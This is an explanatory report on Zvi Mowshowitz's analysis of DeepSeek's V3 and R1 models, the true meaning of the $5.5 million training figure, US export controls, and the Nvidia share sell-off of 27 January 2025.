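# Zvi Mowshowitz on the DeepSeek app surge and the Nvidia sell-off of 27 January 2025

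## From DeepSeek's V3 to the sell-off, December 2024 to 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI industry. Nvidia, the main designer of the chips that AI models run on, lost about $590 billion of market value by the close, more than any company had lost in a day. The common explanation was that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for a few million dollars, so the industry would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. In three posts and a Bloomberg podcast that week, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that investors and the press had misunderstood both the cost and its consequences.

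Mowshowitz came to AI from games and trading. In *Bet on it*, he told McKenzie about roughly ten years of playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering, followed by a spell as a professional sports bettor, a medical startup that failed, a job at the trading firm Jane Street and a year or so of trading cryptocurrency. Much of his betting involved looking for prices that bookmakers had got wrong. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, found a following with weekly COVID-19 updates in 2020 and turned to AI as the pandemic wound down. Gary, a former Magic teammate, says he now writes five times a week. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that since about 2007 he had worried about existential risk from AI, the danger that it destroys humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. He owned Nvidia shares, which he disclosed, and bought more on the day of the fall.

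### DeepSeek and its two models

According to the Wikipedia entry that Tsai (2025) reproduced in *DeepSeek* the day after the crash, DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company owned and solely funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng set DeepSeek up in 2023 and runs it. High-Flyer trades using mathematical models and already had a large stock of AI chips. DeepSeek publishes its main models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the models on their own machines.

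Mowshowitz found it odd for a hedge fund to make something so valuable and give it away. He listed possible motives, from idealism and prestige to mining users' questions for trading ideas, and was very unsure which would win out. But he believed the company when it said it wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any cognitive task at a computer as well as a person, and release it openly. That alarmed him because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

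Training an AI model and running it to answer requests (inference) both take a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips such as Nvidia's. Demand for those chips had made Nvidia the world's largest company, adding nearly $3 trillion to its value in three years, according to McKenna (2025) in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. DeepSeek said it had built its recent models on the H800, a lower-performing Nvidia chip, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. DeepSeek's success therefore raised the question of how much the best chips were worth.

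The first of the two models, V3, came out in late December 2024. It is a general language model like OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided among many specialised sub-networks, or "experts". The model uses only a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. This "mixture of experts" design keeps the computation for each token close to that of a much smaller model, and DeepSeek fitted the design closely to its own hardware. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then one of the best American models, cost $3 and $15.

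In his 31 December post *DeepSeek v3*, Mowshowitz called V3 clearly the best open model and the best at its price. He did not think it was as good as Sonnet, despite what the standard benchmarks suggested. V3 came 22nd on AidanBench, a private test of whether a model can keep producing coherent answers that differ from one another. Users he quoted complained that it repeated itself, sometimes in endless loops, and one who ran his own coding tests found it level with GPT-4o but worse than Sonnet. Mowshowitz concluded that V3 beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks at a tenth of the price, but that the more exciting claim, that it beat Sonnet at one fifty-third of the price, was false. He thought CNBC had been "a bit hoodwinked" on this point. Still, V3 exceeded his expectations, and he told readers to plan on DeepSeek continuing to do well.

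Few people outside the field noticed V3. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* attributes this to timing, since V3 had largely caught up with GPT-4 but the frontier had by then moved to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. The company started from V3 and applied reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mowshowitz described the process in his 22 January post, *On DeepSeek's r1*. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for separating its reasoning from that answer in the required format. The only check on the reasoning itself was that it kept to one language. As training went on, the model wrote increasingly long chains of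 reasoning and began to revisit its first attempts. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment". Mowshowitz thought it was to be expected, since the text such models learn from is full of ordinary problem-solving habits.

Mowshowitz judged R1 "a notch below o1" in quality and further behind o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, but vastly better on price. R1 cost about $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output, while o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. He reduced the advantage to roughly ten times for anyone who wanted only the final answer, because most of what an R1 user pays for is the reasoning. That reduction looks too large. OpenAI also charged for o1's reasoning, although it kept the text hidden, and in a planning test cited in the same post, R1 was 21 times cheaper than o1-preview for similar results.

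He liked R1's visible reasoning best. He often found it more useful than the answer because he could see how the model had interpreted his question and where it had gone wrong.

In the same post, *On DeepSeek's r1*, published five days before the sell-off, Mowshowitz responded to a question from the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had asked whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies, or the makers of AI infrastructure, in light of DeepSeek. Mowshowitz replied that AI companies doing something worthwhile were priced far too low and that R1 did not change this. He made an exception for firms that planned to compete with cheap generic models, because he expected those firms to have thin margins.

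### The app

DeepSeek's iPhone app was out by then. Olivia Moore, a venture investor whom Mowshowitz quoted, dated its release to 11 January (The Week's *Chinese AI chatbot's rise slams US tech stocks* gives the 10th). The app offered both models for free. When it entered the top ten of the US chart, it was getting about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide. Anthropic's Claude app had received about that many in the entire previous month and had not reached the top 200.

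By 25 January the total had reached 1.6 million, according to figures from the market tracker Appfigures in Fortune (2025), which also lists the app as first on the iPhone charts of six countries, including the United States. Accounts differ on when it took first place in the US. Weisenthal wrote that it happened over the weekend, while Aspan (2025), in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*, says Monday morning. Mowshowitz checked the Android chart on his own phone and found DeepSeek eleventh, four places below ChatGPT, with the shopping app Temu first.

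DeepSeek could not keep up with demand. According to a headline that Mowshowitz reproduced on the Monday, the company was restricting new registrations to Chinese mobile numbers. MacStories' *DeepSeek Tops the App Store Charts* reported that logging in had become impossible. The company blamed the poor service on a "large-scale malicious attack". In *DeepSeek*, his follow-up of Wednesday 29 January, Mowshowitz accepted that this might be true but thought that a free, fashionable product running on too few chips could explain the trouble just as well.

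Mowshowitz thought the app did so well because it was free, had no advertisements and used a good model. He thought its visible reasoning made it more interesting to use and led people to trust it. It was also new, everyone was talking about it, and the alarm over DeepSeek was putting it on the news. He suggested tentatively that enthusiasts for open models might have helped by praising it so loudly.

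None of these explanations is based on data about users, and they are hard to separate. The panic can explain only the last part of the app's climb, since the app was in the top ten before the market fell. The earlier part fits a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that many people had only ever used the free "mini" versions of American chatbots and were surprised by what a reasoning model of early 2025 could do.

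The surge is also slightly at odds with Mowshowitz's prediction on 22 January that most casual users would stay with ChatGPT out of habit, even though switching was free. On the 27th he argued that most people had never been serious chatbot users, so they had no habit to break. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the chart whether it is right, because a download doesn't show that anyone gave up another product.

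Mowshowitz also did not think first place meant much. He reproduced a chart from two weeks earlier to show how easily the rankings change. The top app then was RedNote, a Chinese social network that Americans had flocked to as a ban on TikTok approached, and other little-known apps such as Lemon8, Flip and Clapper ranked close behind.

### The market on 27 January

Nvidia's shares were down 10% before the market opened, according to MacRumors' *Budget AI Model DeepSeek Overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*, and 11% when Mowshowitz wrote his post. The loss had passed 13% by late morning and was 16.91% at the close. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore put the loss of market value at $589 billion, while Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, writing for Reuters, put it at $592.7 billion.

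Either figure was more than double the previous record, the $279 billion that Nvidia itself lost on one day in September 2024. The record was due in good part to Nvidia's size. In percentage terms, the fall was only the company's worst since March 2020. Dollar records become easier to break as the largest companies grow, so this one may have been broken by the end of 2026.

Other chip shares fell too. KrASIA's *DeepSeek's open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* reported that the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 9.2%. McKenna reported that in mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down over 19%; Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, was down more than 15%; and ASML, which sells TSMC its most important machines, was down nearly 8%.

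Some of the worst losses were in power stocks, which investors had bought in 2024 because they expected AI data centres to need enormous amounts of electricity. Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* gives closing falls of 20.8% for Constellation Energy, 21.5% for the turbine maker GE Vernova and over 28% for Vistra. Choe reported for the Associated Press that Vistra's loss was the biggest in the S&P 500.

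Most stocks outside AI and its suppliers did fairly well that day. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7% (Lincoln Daily News, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025*, 2025). Choe counted 351 stocks in the S&P 500 that rose. Apple closed 3.3% higher. Meta also rose, although it was spending heavily on AI chips and DeepSeek's models now competed with its own open-weight models. On Tuesday Nvidia gained 8.8% (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia and other tech stocks win back some of Monday's sharp losses*, 2025), recovering a little over two-fifths of Monday's loss.

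By the Monday of the crash, V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week, including four full trading days. Specialists had already written about both at length. Stratechery, a newsletter read by many technology investors, had covered R1 the Tuesday before. Its author admitted on the 27th that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how far the wider argument would spread, especially the part about the US and China. The app had been in the store for more than two weeks. Its chart position and the attention that came with it were new that morning.

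Mowshowitz opened his post that day by writing that the market did not react when DeepSeek released V3 and then R1, but panicked when the company released an app version of its website.

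## What the $5.5 million training figure left out

Much of the alarm that week rested on one figure for DeepSeek's costs, $5.5 million, sometimes rounded to $6 million. The figure is genuine. DeepSeek had published it, with the calculation behind it, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) a month before the sell-off. Mowshowitz accepted the figure but objected to what people took it to mean.

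### How DeepSeek calculated it

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, so the main stage took just under two months and 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours. The last stage, which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant, took only 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

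2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $5.5 million figure is the rental price of the chip time used in the final training run, which produced the model. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that it excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", trial runs in which a team changes or removes part of a design to see how much it matters.

Their wording still made the figure easy to misuse. They called it their "total training costs" and put the caveat in the next sentence, so a reporter who stopped one sentence early would have missed it. The abstract doesn't include the caveat.

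### The costs outside the figure

On the Wednesday, Mowshowitz went through what people had wrongly assumed the figure included. First, the figure is for V3, while the public excitement was about R1. DeepSeek had not yet published the cost of turning V3 into R1. Later that week, Mowshowitz guessed it was a few million dollars, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculated about $1 million.

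Both guesses were too high. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the training cost in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September, and the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the breakdown. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. With 5,000 chip-hours for generating training examples, the R1 step took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. So Mowshowitz was right that the R1 step was missing, but it adds only about 5% to the $5.5 million. Like that figure, the $294,000 covers only final runs and leaves out preparatory experiments, in this case on a smaller model. Any price for R1 must also include the cost of training V3.

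The cluster was a bigger omission. DeepSeek had built and tuned its own, so Mowshowitz thought the market rent for 2,048 chips understated what the run had required. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, used a price of $30,000 for the similar H100 chip in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. At that price, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million. Rent is still a reasonable way to charge V3 for its share, since DeepSeek kept using the cluster after V3's two months of training. Mowshowitz's point holds better for anyone trying to repeat the run, who would first need such a cluster.

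He also listed the engineers, the data and the research into how to do all this. The research may have been the largest of these costs. V3 is cheap to run partly because of "multi-head latent attention", a way of compressing the model's working memory of a conversation. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that a team took several months to develop it. Lambert said the usual method is to settle a design with thousands of small trial runs before the one expensive run. He estimated that such experiments used two to four times as much compute as V3's reported total. The figure also excludes the cost of an early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

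Mowshowitz relied on other people's estimates of DeepSeek's costs as a whole. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the $5 million "almost surely" a marginal cost, the extra cost of one more run once the cluster and staff are in place. The technologist Nabeel Qureshi guessed at more than $1 billion of chips, running costs in the hundreds of millions a year and at least $50 million a year for the V3 report's roughly 150 authors. Lambert put a year of running DeepSeek at about $500 million. Mowshowitz settled on "hundreds of millions" a year, or roughly 35 to 160 times the cost of the final run. Four days after the crash, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them.

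| What is counted | Amount | Multiple of V3's final-run cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run and the R1 step (*DeepSeek-R1*) | $5.87 million | 1.05 |
| V3's final run and the experiments before it (Interconnects) | $17–28 million | 3–5 |
| One year of running the company (Interconnects) | about $500 million | about 90 |
| All servers (Patel and colleagues) | about $1.6 billion | about 290 |

Mowshowitz wrote that the full cost was "orders of magnitude" above $5.5 million. That is true of the company's spending but less clearly true of V3's cost, because DeepSeek's yearly spending also pays for other models and for serving users, and DeepSeek shares its chips with the hedge fund that owns it. Counting only compute, V3 may have cost as little as three times the $5.5 million figure. The top estimate is also uncertain, because Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent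 well over $500 million on hardware, a third of their headline number.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

People who compared $5.5 million with the billions that American companies spend were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a fairer comparison by disclosing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

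Amodei then argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. Developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute, and he guessed that this cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less. V3 was worse than Sonnet, and Amodei put the gap at a factor of two in training cost, which he considered generous to V3. Combining the two factors, V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. An eighth of $45 million is $5.6 million, so if Sonnet cost less than $45 million, as "a few $10M's" suggests it may have, V3 was slightly behind the trend.

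Mowshowitz was "largely inclined to agree", but the argument depends on two guesses by Amodei, who heads a competing company. Amodei's own team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have been about 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet, and if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 beat the trend comfortably. Patel and colleagues also used a fourfold yearly gain, which supports Amodei, but they credited DeepSeek as the first to reach this combination of cost and quality.

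DeepSeek made a large and real saving compared with Meta. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about the same amount of text. Most of that gap probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, also about 11 times as many.

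### Whether DeepSeek lied

Others rejected the number outright. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a chip that US rules barred from China. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state "psyop" meant to make American AI unprofitable. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called the $5 million figure "bogus".

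Mowshowitz did not conclude that DeepSeek had lied. He thought people were misusing the figure, but that Americans "mostly did this to ourselves". He granted that DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie, and he mocked a supporter who wrote that the company never would. But Wang and Khosla had offered no evidence, and many people had a motive to explain DeepSeek away. He would continue to believe that DeepSeek had done the final run on H800s for $5.5 million until he saw something more convincing.

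Epoch AI checked the claim by estimating how much computation the run needed. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed for 55 days, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done more than four times that many, so the run used about 23% of their capacity. Real training never reaches full speed, but 23% is unimpressive, and Epoch AI remarked that the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It found no sign that DeepSeek was underreporting. Amodei pointed out one gap in the check, which is that outsiders can confirm the size of a published model but have to trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens.

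The figure of 50,000 H100s was a garbled version of a more plausible claim. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and two versions made for China, the H800 and the weaker H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and about 10,000 were H800s. Amodei had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews and corrected it in his essay. He wrote that if DeepSeek did have H100s, they must have been smuggled, although Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the export controls.

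So Wang may have been partly right about what DeepSeek owned. That doesn't undermine the V3 figure, since 2,048 H800s is only a fifth of the number Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had. They had also argued that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its January paper because the amount would reveal a bigger stock of chips, and that generating the training examples must have taken a great deal of compute. DeepSeek's later R1 disclosure counts against this, as it put the cost of generating those examples at $10,000. That figure is the company's own, but nothing published since has given Mowshowitz a reason to change his mind.

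### His quarrel with the press

The journalist Karen Hao wrote that DeepSeek had shown relentless scaling to be "not the only, and far from the best" way to develop AI, and that the case for scaling had always owed more to business than to science. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute. The "scaling laws" are the finding that results improve fairly smoothly with scale.

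Mowshowitz quoted several replies alongside her post. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg pointed out that V3 was itself among the largest models, trained on a huge amount of text, and that DeepSeek had "just scaled more efficiently". Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that better algorithms bend the curve relating performance to compute, while scaling moves a company further along it. In a hypothetical example from Amodei's essay, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of reaching 40% to $5 million and of reaching 60% to $50 million, but a company that wants the best model will still spend the $100 million and get a better model than before.

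The replies rebut Hao's phrase "far from the best", because DeepSeek never compared its approach with a larger run using the same methods. They are weaker against the rest of what Hao wrote. The companies that described enormous spending as the only path were also raising money for it, and DeepSeek got close to their models while spending much less. Several of the people replying worked at OpenAI. The claim that DeepSeek's methods would work even better with ten times the compute was still a prediction in January 2025, though years of evidence supported it.

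Mowshowitz was harsher, and less careful, with newspapers and magazines. When Kylie Robison and Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called the earlier valuations of AI companies delusional, he filed the article under "Bad DeepSeek Takes" without arguing against it. There were reasons to doubt those valuations that had nothing to do with the $5.5 million figure. Epoch AI thought R1 was so much cheaper to use than o1 mostly because OpenAI charged a large markup, which a cheap rival could force down. Mowshowitz had written on the Monday that the news was rather terrible for OpenAI.

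In The New York Times, Cade Metz and Mike Isaac reported that DeepSeek had vindicated Meta's strategy of giving its models away. Mowshowitz called this "the exact opposite" of the truth. Meta had meant to lead in open-weight models, and a much smaller company had just overtaken it, reportedly beating even Meta's unreleased Llama model. He is right that Meta had fallen behind. But the reporters' claim makes sense if Meta was betting that open models could keep up with closed ones, because R1 was good evidence that they could, regardless of who built it. Mowshowitz also conceded that Meta could use DeepSeek's published methods more readily than OpenAI or Google could.

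Mowshowitz's complaint about the cost figure is his best supported. On Monday he quoted an anonymous post about Meta, which claimed that each of the dozens of "leaders" in its AI group earned more than V3 had cost to train. By Tuesday, a late-night comedy show was telling viewers that DeepSeek had created R1 from nothing for $6 million.

### Export controls and the race with China

Mowshowitz thought that people had it backwards when they concluded from the low figure that the export controls had failed, or had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to be efficient, and that the US might as well drop them. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips like everyone else, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in November that access to chips was what limited the company. The controls had also had little time to work. Amodei explained that the first rules, in 2022, allowed the H800, which the government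 banned only in October 2023. He thought a few tens of thousands of chips would always get through, but that nobody could hide the purchase of millions.

The two men disagreed about how the controls had affected DeepSeek. Amodei wrote that the company was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventiveness. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had spent so little because it could not get more chips. Interconnects describes custom communication software that DeepSeek wrote to make up for the H800's slower links, which gives his view some support. But this also partly supports the critics, who said that scarcity had made DeepSeek better.

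Mowshowitz was equally opposed to the conclusion that the US must now race. He compared the mood to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He feared that a rush to AGI would sweep aside any effort to make it safe. Amodei's essay therefore dismayed him, even though he agreed with its case for export controls. Amodei wanted the US and its allies to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to help build better AI. Mowshowitz was alarmed to hear this from the head of a company founded to make AI safe. He suggested that the US instead compete with China by letting the best Chinese engineers immigrate.

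He also denied that DeepSeek had made it pointless to regulate models by the amount of compute used to train them. V3 is some evidence against this view, because it came close to the best American models with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

On the Monday he had predicted that the controls would survive, writing that Trump was certainly not going to decide that the Chinese had impressed him and "let them buy our chips". That looked right for a few months, and in April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 by requiring a licence. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump announced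 that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25% share. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is better than any chip DeepSeek said it had used for V3 or R1. Mowshowitz had also expected the Biden administration's "diffusion" rule, which capped chip exports to most of the world, to survive, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Some controls remained, since Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the December deal, but Mowshowitz had badly overestimated how firmly the administration would hold to them.

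## Why he thought the market had moved the wrong way

Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's shares should have risen on 27 January, not just fallen less. Traders call this a wrong-way move, meaning a price change in the opposite direction to the one the news justifies. Anthropic's Amodei said much the same that week, and Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, doubted within hours of the close that DeepSeek was as much of a danger to Nvidia as many people assumed.

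### His argument

He began with the timing. In an efficient market, share prices already reflect everything the public knows, so only new information should move them. Investors had had a month to consider V3 and a week to consider R1. If DeepSeek mattered to Nvidia, Mowshowitz wrote, prices should mostly have reflected it already. He considered the possibility that investors had been waiting to see whether DeepSeek could win a mass audience, and that the app's ranking had shown it could. He accepted that a hit app would help DeepSeek sell other products. But that is a problem for companies that sell chatbots, and much less obviously for one that sells chips, especially when DeepSeek was turning new users away, probably because it had too few chips.

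The timing shows at most that investors were slow, since old news can still be bad news. To argue that the price moved in the wrong direction, Mowshowitz suggested imagining the opposite headline, that AI was "hitting a wall". Nvidia's shares would presumably fall on that, and he hinted that they had done so a few months earlier, when such reports were going around. The logic is sound as far as it goes. Today's price is roughly an average of what the shares would be worth after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely each one is, so if one outcome would lower the price, the opposite outcome must raise it.

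The problem with the headline test is that DeepSeek's news combined two things. It showed that AI was still improving quickly, and the opposite of that is indeed AI hitting a wall. But it also suggested that a good model needs less compute than people had thought, and the opposite of that is news that good models need more. Nvidia might well have risen on that news, in which case selling on the real news was at least consistent. So the test works only if the Jevons paradox applies, meaning that cheaper AI raises the total amount of compute people buy. Mowshowitz believed it did, but the test doesn't establish this.

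Mowshowitz also made this point by citing Olivier Blanchard, the former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Blanchard had suggested, with a smiley, that DeepSeek might have brought the largest one-day gain in expected productivity growth in history. Mowshowitz observed that investors had responded by selling the companies that supply the inputs for that gain.

He attributed the selling to mood. Investors had bought Nvidia for its earnings, its growth prospects, momentum, and fear of missing out, and some also had a faint idea of what AGI would mean. He had thought for a while that momentum was inflating the price but that investors' neglect of AGI was holding it down by more, so the shares were cheap overall. DeepSeek broke the momentum, and borrowing then made the fall worse. Investors who have bought shares with borrowed money must add cash or sell when the price drops far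 enough, and each forced sale pushes the price down further.

Mowshowitz gave no figures for forced selling. His main evidence that the selling had spread beyond reason was that Bitcoin, which is unrelated to DeepSeek, was down 5.4% over 24 hours. The rest of the market fits his diagnosis less well. Most stocks rose that day, including Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, and the losses fell on companies that supply AI computing. Prices would move this way if investors had reasoned that the world would need less compute. Mowshowitz even gave a rational explanation for Apple's rise, which was that Apple needs AI that runs on iPhones rather than the best model in the world, and could now make small versions of R1 for that purpose. It is slightly inconsistent to credit investors with good sense about Apple while attributing Nvidia's fall to mood alone. By Wednesday he had softened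 the diagnosis, writing that narrative and "vibes" mattered but did not explain the whole drop.

Mowshowitz's claim that investors were ignoring AGI explains why he bought, but not why the price changed, since they would have been ignoring it on Friday as well as on Monday.

### What he conceded

He thought some of the falls in share prices were justified. The news was bad for OpenAI, which had a strong new competitor and could expect more, since the cost of entering the business had dropped. It was also bad for Anthropic, xAI and the AI businesses inside Google and Microsoft, although those made up little of what stock market investors were valuing. Meta had lost its lead in open models, and he wrote that it should fire everyone in its generative AI group if they were not panicking. Stiffer Chinese competition was bad for a range of American companies, and he called it "not crazy" to lose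 some faith in American technology generally and sell all of those stocks, but he asked people not to mistake that for a considered judgement about chips.

Mowshowitz also warned that he was writing fast and would no doubt refine his view of the market implications. He owned Nvidia shares, including some he bought that day, so he had a reason to want the fall to be a mistake, but he would also lose money if he was wrong. He may have bought too early, since the shares were down 11% when he wrote and nearly 17% at the close. If he bought at around the price he quoted, that day's purchase had lost 6 or 7% by the evening.

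### Tariffs and insider trading

After the market closed on Monday, Trump threatened tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which include Nvidia's. The journalist Timothy Lee argued in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* that someone had probably tipped off traders about the tariffs. He found the DeepSeek explanation implausible for the same reasons as Mowshowitz, that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips and that R1 had come out a week earlier. He added that neither Nvidia nor TSMC fell again after the announcement, as if investors had already taken it into account. Lee said he could not prove any of this.

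Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, was angrier. He had heard from many people who bought Nvidia because the fall made no sense to them. He thought that insiders with political connections had cheated those buyers, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission had no reason to exist if it couldn't find the culprits.

Mowshowitz was one of those buyers, and he was still "rather confident" that the fall was mostly or entirely due to something else. Trump had made the threat before, so investors already partly knew about it. It was also only a threat, quite possibly a bluff, and could hardly justify a 17% fall. And Nvidia bounced back on Tuesday, when the threat was public. He admitted that he would hesitate a little the next time he was about to buy in a hurry.

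The pattern of losses supports him. A commenter on his Monday post asked why TSMC had lost less than many other AI stocks, since it should have suffered most if the cause was a tariff on Taiwanese chips. Understanding AI itself gives falls of 12% for TSMC and only 6% for AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, which also relies on TSMC's factories. The commenter also asked about power companies, some of which lost 20 to 28%. Tariffs might have delayed a few data centres, but it is hard to see how they would hurt electricity producers that much, whereas a belief that AI needs less compute would hurt them directly. The lack of a second fall is also weak support for Lee's view, because investors who thought Trump was bluffing would also have done nothing.

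One of Lee's readers also objected to his starting point. The reader wrote that DeepSeek had used older and weaker Nvidia chips, which could make Nvidia's newest and most expensive ones look overpriced. This seems right, and it applies to Mowshowitz too. The news isn't necessarily good for Nvidia just because DeepSeek trained on its hardware.

### Emanuel's case against Nvidia

A blog post by Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, is a better candidate for fresh information. On the Friday before the crash, he wrote nearly 12,000 words on why Nvidia's shares were too expensive. By Saturday night, about 1,500 people were reading the post at a time, and well-known investors were sharing it with millions of followers. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a candidate for the most influential short-selling research report ever.

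Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarised Emanuel's argument. Nvidia's position rested on good drivers, CUDA (the programming system that most AI software uses), fast links between chips, and enormous profits it could reinvest in research. Emanuel thought all of these were under threat. Newer programming tools let developers write code once and run it on several makers' chips. The startup Cerebras was building giant chips that reduce the need for links. Nvidia's profits gave everyone a reason to compete, and its biggest customers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, were all designing their own chips. Yet the shares cost about 20 times the sales expected for 2025, so even a modest disappointment would hurt the share price.

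The essay discussed DeepSeek last. Emanuel believed that it had trained its models about 45 times more efficiently than its competitors, and he suggested that, at least naively, demand for compute might fall by a factor of 25 or 30. He granted that fast growth might outweigh even that. DeepSeek's own numbers do not support a saving that large. Even compared with Meta's largest Llama model, V3 cut chip-hours by a factor of only about 11.

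Mowshowitz thought Emanuel had a good argument about competition, and said it was not implausible that people overestimated Nvidia's defences. But he strongly disagreed that the industry had bought far too much compute. He also teased Emanuel for publishing one of the best-timed warnings in market history without betting against the shares, and instead making money from it by charging hedge funds $1,000 an hour to talk to him.

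Emanuel guessed that the post had prompted Nvidia employees to sell shares they had held for years, because it had more readers in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city. Nobody has shown that they sold. But the post does weaken the argument from timing. Most of its facts were old, but few professional investors had put them together. At the end of that week, 61 of the 67 analysts who covered Nvidia still rated it a buy, and none rated it a sell. If a persuasive synthesis reached thousands of investors over a weekend, a fall on Monday is easier to explain. It would still mean that the market had been slow, which was half of Mowshowitz's complaint.

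### The short run, sanctions and headlines

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, expected cheaper AI to be good for most big technology companies. He explained Monday's falls by saying that his picture was "of the long run; today is the short run". Mowshowitz took this as an admission that the market had moved the wrong way. He replied that investors are supposed to price in the long run today, so nobody can coherently say that a price should fall now and rise next week unless they think markets are inefficient.

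That is a fair reply to the sentence, but Stratechery made other points about Nvidia. It argued that American labs had put little effort into optimisation because buying better chips was easier, and that DeepSeek had shown an alternative. Companies might now run models on single AMD chips, where AMD's poor links between chips would matter less, or on chips built only for inference. Thompson thought Nvidia would be fine in the end but that its shares faced "a lot more uncertainty that hasn't been priced in". Mowshowitz didn't answer this part of the argument. If Thompson was right, some fall was justified, because investors pay less for profits they are less sure of.

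He also quoted a list of possible reasons from Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee. Investors might expect tighter limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or they might think a strong free model would make it harder for some American labs to raise money, leaving fewer rich customers for chips. The only reason that made no sense to Roon was that the world would want less compute. The first reason soon gained support. On Wednesday the shares fell by about 5% on reports that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on sales of the H20 to China, and Mowshowitz accepted that as "a real decline". But if those reports lowered the shares by only about 5%, the mere expectation of restrictions on Monday can't explain most of a 17% fall.

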